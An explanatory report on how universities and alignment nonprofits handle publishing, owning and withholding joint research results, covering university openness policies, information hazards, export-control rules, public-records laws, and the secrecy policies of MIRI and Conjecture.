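# Publishing, owning and withholding results in joint AI alignment research by universities and nonprofits

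## What does each side bring to a joint project, and where do their rules conflict?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make advanced AI systems act as people intend, without unintended harmful behaviour. AI companies do a large share of it, and universities and alignment nonprofits do some of the rest. These nonprofits are charities and similar bodies, outside any university, that work mainly on alignment. One fund for this research, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, opened in 2025 with money from governments, companies and philanthropies, and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round.

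In a joint project, the university supplies faculty, doctoral students and research computing, and can offer degrees and academic posts. The nonprofit may supply money, engineers or its own research agenda, and can usually hire faster. Universities often find it hard to spend flexibly on technical and administrative support, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017), in which Open Philanthropy, a large funder, explains why it paid a nonprofit to fill that gap.

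Both sides also bring rules, which they developed separately. American universities settled their principles on publishing decades before alignment research existed. Some alignment nonprofits have since written their own rules to address a different concern, that a correct result might cause harm once released. Few contracts between the two are public, so outsiders must learn about their arrangements mostly from policies, grant terms and the history of particular projects.

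### What a project produces

The term "project results" covers everything a joint project produces: theorems, papers, code, datasets, model weights and inventions. These results differ in how far anyone can own or withhold them.

A theorem is the hardest kind of result to own, because nobody can patent or copyright a mathematical truth as such. The only way to control one is to keep it secret. One piece of alignment theory is logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. It appears in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

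Academic authors usually own their papers, and disputes over papers tend to be about when they are published and whose names go on them. Disputes over code are more often about permission, since the people who wrote a program and want to give it away may not own it. An alignment dataset might contain thousands of prompts that make a model misbehave, which would be as useful to an attacker as to a tester. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model and alter it, and the copy can't be recalled.

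AI researchers have customarily given much of this away. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review for AI companies, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues write that researchers in the field often post their papers on public repositories and freely share their code and many of their datasets.

### Freedom to publish, and reasons to hold back

Academic freedom is the freedom of scholars to teach, to study what they choose and to publish what they find. The standard American text is the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and an association of colleges agreed on. It gives teachers, including researchers with a university post but no classes, "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results" if they carry out their other academic duties adequately. Under the statement, research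 for financial gain calls for an understanding with the university.

The statement gives professors the freedom to publish but no duty to do so, so a professor who withholds a result does not violate it. It does not protect employees of nonprofits, who generally publish what their employer allows.

The main reason to withhold a result is that it may be an information hazard. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined this as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could do harm or help someone to do harm. This definition is very broad because harm need only be possible, so a result can be an information hazard and still be worth publishing. Bostrom catalogued such hazards but left open how to weigh them against the benefits of knowing more.

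Bostrom distinguishes data hazards from idea hazards. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which is enough for a reader who can work out the details. Model weights seem to be data hazards, while a new insight into how models learn seems to be an idea hazard.

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the two companies will not publish their methods. Neither company had to satisfy a university's publication policy. Withholding the methods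 keeps the details from spreading, but the announcement still reveals that the weaknesses exist. Bostrom had pointed out that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to achieve it.

Misuse risk, one of two information hazards that recur in alignment research, is the risk that a published finding helps someone do deliberate harm. Wasil and colleagues use the term for when a person instructs an AI system to cause harm or undermine security, and their examples include cyberattacks, drone strikes and state surveillance.

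Acceleration risk is the risk that a published finding speeds up the building of more capable AI before anyone can make it safe. Even a conscientious engineer at a rival company could cause this harm, so vetting readers for bad intentions may reduce misuse risk but do little about acceleration risk. Wasil and colleagues think that OpenAI's release of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, probably hastened the spread of similar models, partly through publicity and partly by revealing algorithmic insights.

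### Four terms from intellectual property law

A patent lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for 20 years from the date of application. In exchange, the holder must disclose how the invention works, so a patent can't be used to keep it secret.

Copyright gives its owner control over copying and adapting a particular expression, such as the text of a paper or the code of a program. It arises automatically when someone writes the work down, and it does not restrict the use of the underlying ideas.

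A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so it stops being a trade secret once it is published.

An open licence lets anyone use, copy, change and share a work on stated conditions, such as crediting the author. Only the rights holder, or someone authorised by the holder, can grant one. A research team therefore cannot release code its university owns under an open licence unless the university agrees, either case by case or through a general policy.

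### Four roles for a nonprofit

Under university rules, ownership of a result depends mainly on who employs the researcher, whose premises are used and who funds the work. The partner's charitable status and the danger of the result make little difference. Who pays for an engineer's work and where it is done can therefore determine whether a university has a claim to the code.

The University of California, for example, is home to an alignment research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at its Berkeley campus. Under the university's *Policy on Inventions, Patents, and Innovation Transfer* (2024), it owns intellectual property that anyone covered by the policy creates, "wholly or partially", in the course of university employment, with university research facilities, or with gifts, grants or contracts that came through the university. The policy excludes scholarly works whose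 copyright passes to their academic authors. This exempts most papers, but not inventions or much of the code. Other universities have different ownership rules.

When a nonprofit funds a university's work, what it may ask for in return depends on whether the university books the money as a gift or as a sponsored award. Under the University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022), a gift is made with charitable intent, brings the funder no substantial benefit and leaves it no control. Money is always a sponsored award if the funder receives rights in the university's intellectual property, directs how the results reach the public, or has its proprietary software tested as part of the work. The testing rule could apply to a nonprofit that wants academics to probe a model it has not released. A funder's right to approve press releases does not affect the classification,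 and neither does its own label for the money, since private foundations call almost every payment a "grant".

Stanford University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (1979) makes much the same distinction. A gift gives the donor no deliverables and no rights to intellectual property, while a sponsored project is based on a formal written agreement, usually with a detailed statement of work.

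UIDP, a membership body for universities and companies, advises in *Contract Accord 11* that a company cannot make a gift conditional on previewing research before publication. If a university applied the same rule to nonprofits, a nonprofit donor that wanted to check manuscripts for dangerous content would need a sponsored-project contract, which would have to satisfy the university's rules on publication.

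The nonprofit can also employ some of the project team itself. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, or BERI (2017), proposed to employ an engineer for CHAI, whose tasks would include helping to open-source the group's software. The University of California applies its policy to people it does not employ if they use its research facilities or work under its grants. They must sign an acknowledgement of the university's ownership before they start, and ensure that their contracts with other employers do not conflict with their obligations to the university.

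An engineer who works in a campus laboratory could thus have obligations to both the university and the nonprofit over the same code, but would have obligations only to the nonprofit if they did the work in its office, on its machines and with its money. Campus leaders can grant exceptions. The University of California's *UC Policy on Inventions, Patents, and Innovation Transfer*, a set of questions and answers on the policy, lists visiting researchers and people with dual appointments among those who have received them.

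As a subcontractor, the nonprofit takes on part of a project for which the university holds the grant. Its rights and obligations depend almost entirely on the terms of the subcontract, which universities call a subaward. The University of California holds a subaward's recipient to the university's own policy only where those terms explicitly say so, so two nonprofits could do identical work for the same campus and end up with different rights. If the nonprofit instead pays the university for a defined piece of work, the university will treat the nonprofit as a sponsor.

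Finally, a nonprofit researcher and a professor may write a paper together without a contract or any payment between their institutions. The professor is still bound by university policy. At the University of California, that means reporting every invention, even one the inventor believes the university does not own. The nonprofit researcher answers only to the nonprofit, provided they work off university premises and without university funding. If the two disagree about whether to release a result, they have no prior agreement on who decides.

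The same nonprofit may pay for a study, lend it an engineer and co-author the paper. Read plainly, California's phrase "wholly or partially" could let the university claim otherwise independent software because it ran on a campus computing cluster for a few hours.

### Where the rules collide

Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969) bars secret research, while MIRI announced in 2018 that most of its results would be nondisclosed by default, meaning that they stay internal unless someone decides to release them. These are probably the two positions on publishing that are furthest apart. Many alignment nonprofits prefer open release, and a university is more likely to disagree with them about ownership than about publishing.

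| Conflict | Rule on the university side | Rule on the nonprofit side |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing against withholding | Stanford University ordinarily lets a sponsor delay a paper by 90 days at most, and never in order to suppress it | MIRI (2018) keeps most results internal without an explicit decision to release them |
| University ownership against open release | The University of California owns what people create in its employment, with its research facilities or with its funding, apart from most scholarly works | A custom of the field more than a written rule: share papers, code and datasets freely, as Wasil and colleagues describe |
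| Academic credit against unpublished work | Stanford University does not count work towards appointment or promotion unless its whole Advisory Board can examine it, and accepts no secret thesis for a degree | MIRI (2018) asks its researchers to put new findings ahead of writing them up for others |

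## Why do universities refuse to let a partner block publication?

A publication restriction is a contract term that lets an outside party block or change what researchers publish. American research universities generally refuse such terms, whether the partner is a company, a charity or a military agency. They want to prevent selective reporting, which means publishing some results and leaving out others because of how they turned out. They also want students to be able to publish the work that earns them a degree. Finally, freely publishable research is exempt from most export controls, and universities want to keep that exemption.

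Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every published sentence is true. Suppose a nonprofit sponsors twenty tests of an alignment method that does nothing, and each test has a one-in-twenty chance of showing an effect by luck. On average, one test will look like a success. If the nonprofit can block papers and lets only that one appear, readers will believe the method works. The nonprofit could do this without intending to deceive anyone. Staff who have spent years on a research agenda may be quicker to judge a result dangerous to publish when it counts against that agenda, and outsiders can't check that judgement because they never see the results.

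Refusing to let a partner block publication can prevent research. The Stanford economist Alvin Roth (2021) wrote in a blog post, *Data use agreements, and university research policies regarding restrictions on publication*, that several organisations had offered to share data for research since the start of that year. Roth had declined more than once because their publication terms conflicted with Stanford's policy and, Roth thought, with those of most other universities. The post does not name the organisations or describe the studies, so it is evidence that the rule stops some research, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

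Roth also quoted *Waiting for data*, a 2020 *Science* article by Michelle Mello and colleagues, who had asked university negotiators about such agreements. Disputes over publication rights and ownership were less common than disputes over privacy or liability, but serious when they arose. Mello and colleagues thought universities were probably spending too much time on liability terms for low-risk data, and urged them to stay "resolute" on publication.

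### Stanford's policy, clause by clause

Stanford's faculty senate adopted its policy on secret research in April 1969, during student protests against classified military research on campus. The current version, from 2016, ordinarily forbids secret projects and defines a project as secret if it meets any of three tests.

A project is secret if any part of the documents that establish it cannot be freely published. A confidential annex listing the topics a nonprofit considers dangerous would therefore make the project secret before any research began.

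A project is also secret if the university can reasonably expect an outside sponsor to restrict publication for more than 90 days. The 90 days give the sponsor time to check whether a paper would reveal information it is entitled to keep confidential.

A project fails the remaining test if its confidential data are so central that a group member without access to them could not take part fully in all the intellectually significant work. Suppose a nonprofit lends a laboratory an unreleased model, lets two named people study it and forbids them to describe it to the rest of the group. If the model is the main object of study, the project probably fails, even if nobody has restricted the final paper. Stanford University's *Export Controls and Stanford's Openness in Research Policy* therefore allows nondisclosure agreements only for information that is "substantially remote" from the intellectual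 core of the research.

A sponsor may review a manuscript and comment on it within the 90 days. Stanford University allows this only if there is no reason, at the start, to expect that the sponsor will try to suppress the paper or impose substantive changes. A nonprofit's announced policy of withholding most of its results is arguably such a reason, even if the contract only lets the nonprofit review the draft.

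A review for hazards would also bring extra scrutiny inside the university. Stanford University's *Openness in Research Checklist* tells staff to refer a contract to a senior official if it lets the sponsor review work before publication for anything other than patents and proprietary information. The official can still approve the contract.

Stanford University's Vice Provost and Dean of Research can approve a longer delay when it is in the best interests of the research. The request must include the rationale, a description of who will have authority over publication decisions, and terms that let the investigator publish within a defined period whatever else happens. A nonprofit could therefore ask for a year to warn AI companies about a flaw, but not for a hold that lasts until it judges release safe. Stanford also accepts delays of up to 24 months in multi-site clinical trials, where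 a committee gathers the data and decides on joint publications.

The terms are stricter for students. A student should not begin a thesis that has a substantial chance of having to be kept secret, and faculty may not assign a student to a project if an extended publication delay could hold up the thesis. A hazardous finding in the third year of a doctorate is harder to deal with. The student broke no rule in choosing the topic, but Stanford University still won't accept a secret thesis, so the student must publish the finding, leave it out or find other material.

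The rule on appointments requires only that the Advisory Board, a faculty body that reviews appointments and promotions, be able to examine a candidate's work. A young professor could in principle show the board an unpublished finding in confidence and have it count. But universities rely heavily on letters from outside experts, who cannot assess work they have not read.

An outside party has a right to object only to protect confidential information that it supplied. It must promise to review the draft quickly, to object for no other reason, and to identify the "sentence or sentences" that would reveal the information. If a nonprofit gives a professor 500 confidential prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, it may ask the professor to remove the three that appear in an appendix. It has no right to object to the publication of a new attack that the professor discovers while studying the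 prompts. This is the main gap for a nonprofit worried about information hazards, because the project's findings may be the dangerous part.

### How other universities differ

Other universities take much the same position, but their limits and exceptions differ. The comparison below draws on Harvard University's *Openness in Research* (2014), Northeastern University's *Policy on Openness In Research* (2008), the University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* (2012) and Arizona State University's *Publication* (2004). The universities have since revised most of these documents.

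| University | Ordinary limit on review or delay | Who can allow more |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | 90 days | The Vice Provost and Dean of Research, if the delay has a defined end |
| Harvard University | 30 days for sponsor review | The dean of the school together with the research vice provost's office, in rare cases |
| Northeastern University | No period in the policy | The Senior Vice Provost for Research, in rare cases |
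| University of Oregon | 60 days for sponsor review; 90 in total with screening for intellectual property | The research vice president's office, with advice from a mostly faculty committee in unusual cases |
| Arizona State University | 30 days for sponsor review; 90 in total with a patent filing | Research administrators, through a publication waiver |

The exceptions matter more to an alignment nonprofit than the number of days. Northeastern University's comes closest to a safety exception. The university recognises that in "a few compelling instances" society's best interests will weigh against open exchange, but the research must also be critically important to the university's mission and serve "a demonstrable greater good". A team that had found a cheap way to strip the safeguards from widely used models could make that case without mentioning trade secrets or the military.

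Harvard University accepts that in some sensitive areas of technology, immediate distribution of the results would be inappropriate. The word "immediate" fits a delay better than a permanent ban. Harvard weighs the knowledge a project might produce against possible damage to the climate for open research, and expects restricted projects to remain a small fraction of its work. It also bans sponsors from requiring approval of the text, but exempts its business school's case studies.

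The University of Oregon has the most detailed approach to exceptions, with a streamlined process for several classes of restriction, including those that protect endangered species, human subjects and the cultural property of a people. The exact location of a rare animal is true information that could help someone do harm, so Oregon already accepts withholding for something like an information hazard. AI is not on its list, so a nonprofit that wanted to restrict a dangerous AI result would have to go through the committee, which considers whether the research would still have substantial public benefit, whether students could still graduate and whether the restriction would close off a large area of inquiry to other researchers at Oregon.

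Oregon's delay rule is less flexible. It permits delays beyond 90 days only when they are needed to secure intellectual property, so a longer delay for safety would have to qualify as some other kind of restriction.

### An outsider's veto and a researcher's own restraint

These policies limit what a university may promise to an outsider. They mostly leave researchers free to withhold their own results, though Oregon expects results to appear within a reasonable time. A professor who agrees with a nonprofit's warning may choose not to publish a paper, but may not accept, through the university, a grant that lets the nonprofit make that decision.

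Arizona State University's *Proprietary Research* (2017) makes the distinction almost explicit when it notes that the university's policies do not prohibit "self-imposed restrictions based upon the professional ethics of a particular discipline". This sentence appears in a paragraph about consulting and leaves of absence, so it is a little uncertain how widely it applies. It is also easier to apply in a field such as medicine, which has long-established codes of professional ethics. Alignment research has no comparable code on what to withhold, and a professor who relied on this sentence would have to argue that one exists.

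Because the professor is free not to publish, the nonprofit can try to persuade the professor to withhold a result, but it cannot be sure the result will stay unpublished. The professor may later decide to publish, and the professor's decision to withhold does not bind the rest of the team. Arizona State University holds that students as well as investigators must have the right to publish their results, so a doctoral student could in principle publish a finding that the supervisor wanted to withhold.

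A sponsor with no veto can still decline to renew a grant, and a professor who depends on that grant may give in to the sponsor's concerns. University policies do not remove this pressure, but they do ensure that a researcher who is willing to lose the money can publish.

The policies fit less well when the nonprofit co-authors a paper but doesn't fund the research. Stanford's 90-day test covers restrictions by an "outside sponsor", and its ban on restrictive agreements applies to grants and contracts to carry out research. Two people who write a paper together may have no sponsor and no such grant or contract. Other universities' policies have broader wording. Northeastern University objects to any "required external approval" of results before publication, which could include a rule that a co-author's employer must approve the paper. Arizona State University limits restrictions in "grants,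 contracts, and other agreements".

One of the University of Oregon's streamlined exceptions allows publication control in a project that a nonprofit manages, if the nonprofit has a clear mission to publish contributors' work. An alignment nonprofit that releases nearly everything might qualify, but one that withholds its results by default almost certainly would not.

Even without an agreement, a nonprofit researcher whose employer objects can hold up a co-authored paper, because journals and conferences commonly expect every author to approve a submission. None of the five policies directly addresses this, and a university would probably treat it as a disagreement between authors. Unless the professor has promised confidentiality, the remaining option is to write a separate paper on the same ideas, since copyright does not protect ideas.

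### What a restriction can cost under export law

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology with both civil and military uses. The fundamental research exclusion exempts openly publishable research from these controls.

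The exclusion grew out of a Cold War directive, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as NSDD-189. The Reagan administration issued it because Eastern Bloc countries were acquiring American technology for military use. A National Academy of Sciences study had concluded in 1982 that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to this transfer, so the directive made it policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research, the government was to classify it.

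The current rule is section 734.8 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. It defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Work does not qualify if the team has agreed to limits on it "for proprietary or national security reasons". A team can apply the rule in four steps:

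1. Decide whether the result is "technology" or "software" at all. Technology means, roughly, information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) confirmed that other information falls outside the regulations. A theorem about idealised agents will usually fall outside them too.
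2. If the result is technology or software, check whether it came from fundamental research and whether the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. If so, the exclusion applies and the team can stop here.
3. If the exclusion does not apply, look for the item on the government's control list. Many items have no specific entry and usually need no licence.
4. If the list does cover the item, consider who will receive it, because the need for a licence depends on the recipient's nationality, institution and intended use.

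Some kinds of review before publication do not affect the exclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts a temporary delay to protect patent rights, and a sponsor's check that a paper does not accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor provided. But the University of California warns its researchers that research no longer counts as fundamental if the sponsor reviews the results to decide whether it wants them published. Results regain that status once all the restrictions have expired or been removed.

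Export regulations affect foreign students because revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7* explains that the exclusion lets people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents join a project without a deemed-export licence. The exclusion covers only the research results, so a foreign student may still need a licence to see controlled information that a partner brings to the project.

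If a team loses the exclusion and its work is on the control list, the university may have to get a licence for a foreign student or keep that student away from part of the research. Harvard and Northeastern both say in their policies that they do not want to single out foreign students and scholars in this way. Many doctoral students in AI at American universities are foreign citizens, so this could easily happen.

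For most alignment theory, though, losing the exclusion would change little, because the work is not controlled anyway. Controls on model weights have also loosened. A January 2025 rule added certain AI model weights to the control list, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that a new rule removed the entry for model weights on 19 November 2026. Other entries, such as those for some encryption software and tools for breaking into computers, could still cover parts of an alignment project.

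Someone at the university has to check whether a licence is needed, even when none is. Arizona State University warns that losing the exemption would require substantial administrative effort and could bring substantial penalties. A university that handles thousands of contracts may prefer to refuse restrictions as a rule rather than check each case against the control list.

The exclusion is based on NSDD-189, a directive that Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes as still current but under pressure, mainly from concern about research ties with China. One bill in Congress would deny universities federal funds for fundamental research conducted with certain Chinese institutions. But COGR, an association of research universities, reported in 2025 that the Defense Department had reaffirmed its commitment to the directive.

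### Does a restriction made for safety count?

An alignment nonprofit might argue that its restrictions don't stop a project from counting as fundamental research under export law. The definition mentions only restrictions for "proprietary or national security reasons", and a nonprofit that fears faster AI development may be restricting publication for neither reason.

This argument is probably too optimistic. Besides meeting the definition, researchers must intend to publish the result and be free to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not consider a result "intended to be published" if the researchers have accepted restrictions on its publication, even for good motives, and its list of acceptable reviews does not include a review for safety. When it explained the 2016 text, the Bureau said that the intention to publish is what takes research outside the regulations. A short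 delay for safety, after which the team is certain to publish, has a better chance of keeping the research outside them. The Bureau removed the words "or delay" from its draft because papers often appear late for reasons unrelated to their content.

The best precedent comes from influenza research. In 2011, two teams funded by the US government, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, sought to publish ways of making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets in separate cages. Gottron and Shea (2012) explain in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* that the experiments might help the world prepare for a pandemic but might also make one more likely. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, first recommended leaving out details that could enable direct misuse, citing both public health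 and national security (NSABB, 2012). Under the plan, only people with a need to know would see the full papers.

Both teams reluctantly agreed, and export controls then applied to their work. According to GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), researchers lose their exemption from these controls if they agree to limit access "for whatever reason". When the board met again, its international experts could read the new drafts only after the American and Dutch governments had granted export licences, and they had to hand back their paper copies. Officials told the board that legal and security obstacles had made selective sharing impossible, which left a choice between full publication and none. The board supported full publication.

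The case shows how an attempt at managed access, where only vetted people receive hazardous material, can fail for legal reasons and end in complete release. It is an imperfect test because the events predate the current text, national security was one of the reasons for the restriction, and information about making viruses more contagious is much more likely to be controlled than a typical alignment result.

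Export law also treats a partner's veto and a researcher's own decision to withhold a result alike. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that a result can become subject to the regulations if a researcher, institution or company decides to keep it "restricted or proprietary". A professor who withholds controlled software for ethical reasons may therefore comply with university policy and still need a licence to show it to a foreign student.

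Co-authors can have the same effect. Berkeley Lab's *Export Compliance Fundamental Research Decision Tree* (2020) has researchers check for restrictions from authors and inventors as well as sponsors. The team may safely send drafts to foreign co-authors while it intends to publish, because the Bureau of Industry and Security treats such drafts as published. If a nonprofit co-author then persuades the team to withhold the paper, new exchanges lose that protection.

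### Public-records laws

A public university may also be unable to keep a partner's information secret. Many universities are public bodies, and public-records laws let anyone request documents from them, usually without giving a reason. If a nonprofit emails a hazardous dataset to a professor at one of these universities, the university may have to release it on request unless an exemption applies.

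Arizona State University expects its agreements on proprietary information to state that the university is subject to Arizona's Public Records Act. It will protect a sponsor's information only if the information qualifies as proprietary or confidential under Arizona law, although a separate statute gives the university some exemptions. A nonprofit therefore can't protect a file just by labeling it "hazardous"; the file must also fit one of the legal categories.

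The California Public Records Act covers the University of California, including CHAI, the alignment group at Berkeley. It generally exempts records when the public interest in withholding them clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. In *Humane Society of the United States v. Superior Court* (2013), a state appeals court let the university use this exemption to withhold researchers' prepublication communications about a study of egg farming, because it accepted that disclosure would harm academic research. A university could make a similar argument about a dangerous AI result, but it would have to justify withholding the particular records requested. Keeping records on the nonprofit's own server makes disclosure less likely but still possible, because the act covers records that a public agency uses as well as those it retains.

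The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers universities in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, while Scotland has its own act. Section 22A exempts information from a continuing research programme if somebody intends to publish a report of the research and early disclosure would be likely to harm the programme, its participants or the university. The report need not contain the requested information, so the exemption could cover a dangerous dataset that a published paper uses but leaves out. The university must still weigh the public interest. The exemption is hard to apply once the programme has ended, and it does not cover a project if nobody intends to publish a report. The university would then need another exemption, such as the ones for danger to health or safety and for information that an outsider supplied in confidence.

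State public-records acts generally do not apply to private universities such as Stanford, Harvard and Northeastern. This gives a nonprofit with hazardous material to share some reason to prefer partnering with a private university, or to let a professor at a public one study the material without receiving a copy.

### Were the rules written for a different kind of secrecy?

Critics can fairly object that these policies were written with other partners in mind. Stanford adopted its rules amid a dispute over military research, NSDD-189 responded to Soviet espionage, and most of the permitted delays concern patents and trade secrets. A commercial or military partner gains an advantage over rivals by keeping a result secret. An alignment nonprofit that withholds a dangerous finding may gain nothing, and the people it hopes to protect include its rivals. On this view, universities are applying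 a rule against self-interested secrecy to a partner whose secrecy serves the public.

The strength of the objection depends on what the nonprofit wants. If it wants a veto, its good motives don't help its case much, because a university can't verify them in advance and a contract gives the same power to a partner that later turns out to be mistaken or biased. A veto can also leave a student without a thesis, whether or not the sponsor is a charity. A nonprofit that only wants the university to take hazards seriously has a better case. These five policies offer little guidance on results that are dangerous in themselves, apart from Northeastern's exception for the interests of society and Harvard's for sensitive technology.

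The time limits are the hardest part to defend on safety grounds. Ninety days is enough to prepare a patent application and often enough to repair a software flaw. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for such flaws, gives companies the same period before it publishes. Acceleration risk can't be repaired in the same way, because an insight that would help companies build more capable AI may be just as dangerous on the ninety-first day. Even the longer delays at Stanford must have a fixed end, so a nonprofit that wants to prevent the insight's release has to persuade the researchers themselves.

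## Why do some alignment nonprofits withhold findings, and does withholding work?

Alignment nonprofits that withhold findings mostly do so because a result that helps people align AI may also help companies build more capable AI. MIRI went furthest in 2018, when it made most of its research nondisclosed by default. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, it was the first AI research organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the move useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. It has generated some data, but far less than a proper comparison would need.

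### Why MIRI chose to work in private

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained in an announcement why MIRI had decided to withhold findings. MIRI was pursuing what it called deconfusion, which means understanding a topic, such as what "optimisation" is, well enough to discuss it without talking nonsense.

Soares argued that it is very hard to predict what such an insight will lead to. MIRI's results might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound so that the user knows how large the error might be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI ought to spread results of that kind widely. The results might instead be like probability theory, which can't classify a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. In that case, publishing them might bring dangerous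 AI closer. It could take a long time to tell which kind they were, so Soares wanted caution and possibly very long delays before publishing.

Privacy also seemed to help MIRI's researchers think. Some had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the policy, they could share an idea with colleagues immediately and consider its dangers before releasing it more widely. The evidence for this is thin, because it consists of the researchers' own impressions and the lack of ordinary interruptions at a retreat could also have helped.

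Soares also had reasons for withholding that had little to do with danger. Writing papers takes time, and Soares doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. The physicist Michael Faraday filled notebooks with observations about electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations, and Soares thought most readers could wait for the equivalent of Maxwell's equations. In a joint project, a professor or student can write the paper if the nonprofit is only short of time, but their offer makes the problem worse if the nonprofit fears that publishing will speed up AI development.

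Soares wrote in the announcement that he expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, judge their abilities, get feedback and raise money. He also expected it to create social and logistical burdens and to hurt collaboration with outsiders working on the same problems. He invited those outsiders to get in touch or consider joining MIRI. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy until money became less scarce.

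MIRI agreed to at least one exception. Evan Hubinger joined after an internship at OpenAI to work on inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it for. MIRI accepted that this research would stay public by default, though Hubinger still intended to check each result for harmful effects. Soares thought that if everyone involved in a research programme thinks it should obviously be public, it should be, without much bureaucracy. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) includes a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI among Hubinger's public work.

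A university could ask for the same arrangement, in which the nonprofit exempts a whole research agenda in advance so that the two sides don't have to argue over each paper. But the nonprofit would have to judge how dangerous the agenda is before seeing any results, which Soares described as very difficult.

In 2023, MIRI shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, having largely lost hope that technical alignment research would succeed in time. It still supports a small amount of that research, according to *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, but most of its recent output is for the public, including a bestselling book and a draft international agreement. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) mentions six new papers by its governance team for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. MIRI does not seem to have announced an end to the 2018 policy, but the policy presumably affects a much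 smaller share of its work than before.

### Conjecture's rules on who may know what

Conjecture was a company rather than a nonprofit, but it published its secrecy rules in unusual detail. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets three levels of secrecy. The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. It would not cover a dataset that would help a criminal but not an AI developer.

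| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to make the information more widely available |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | To make it private: every project member and the company's infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Particular groups, such as another alignment organisation | To make it public: every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody, since the information is already out |

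Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. Any new project that might conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start as secret. If a staff member asked for secrecy, Leahy had to justify a refusal. Project members could object to sharing a secret with someone new, but Leahy settled disputes and could veto a newcomer even if the whole team wanted that person. A busy coordinator could therefore delay a project by being slow to approve a collaborator.

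Conjecture defined hazards broadly. Code that trains neural networks faster was an obvious example, but staff also had to hide the company's interest in training techniques that others had already published, because revealing that interest might draw attention to the techniques.

The company kept its lists short because a secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99^30, or 74%. It falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if each person's chance is 90%. This assumes that people leak independently of one another.

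The policy also covered joint projects. Each organisation's coordinator would have access, and both sides would choose one or more people they trusted to decide whether to release the results. A university would struggle with the rest of the policy. A doctoral student on a secret project could publish a thesis only with the consent of every other member and most of the outside advisers. Conjecture also promised to dismiss anyone who leaked deliberately, including its senior leaders, but a university could hardly dismiss a tenured professor for publishing.

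Keeping secrets can be hard on people. Conjecture noted that many of its staff were young immigrants who mostly socialised with colleagues, largely by talking about work. It warned that stressed or isolated people are more likely to leak, and considered giving everyone at least some work they could discuss.

Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, so that their researchers could talk more freely with one another. Several people voiced support, but Conjecture reported that no other organisation had publicly committed to doing so. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, and he moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI.

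### How open is EleutherAI, and how closed is Apollo Research?

Leahy had also co-founded EleutherAI, which takes a very different approach. It began in 2020 as a group of online volunteers who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe research that anyone can watch and contribute to at every stage. Some of the co-authors worked or studied at New York University, Cambridge and Brown, so the approach evidently suits people at universities.

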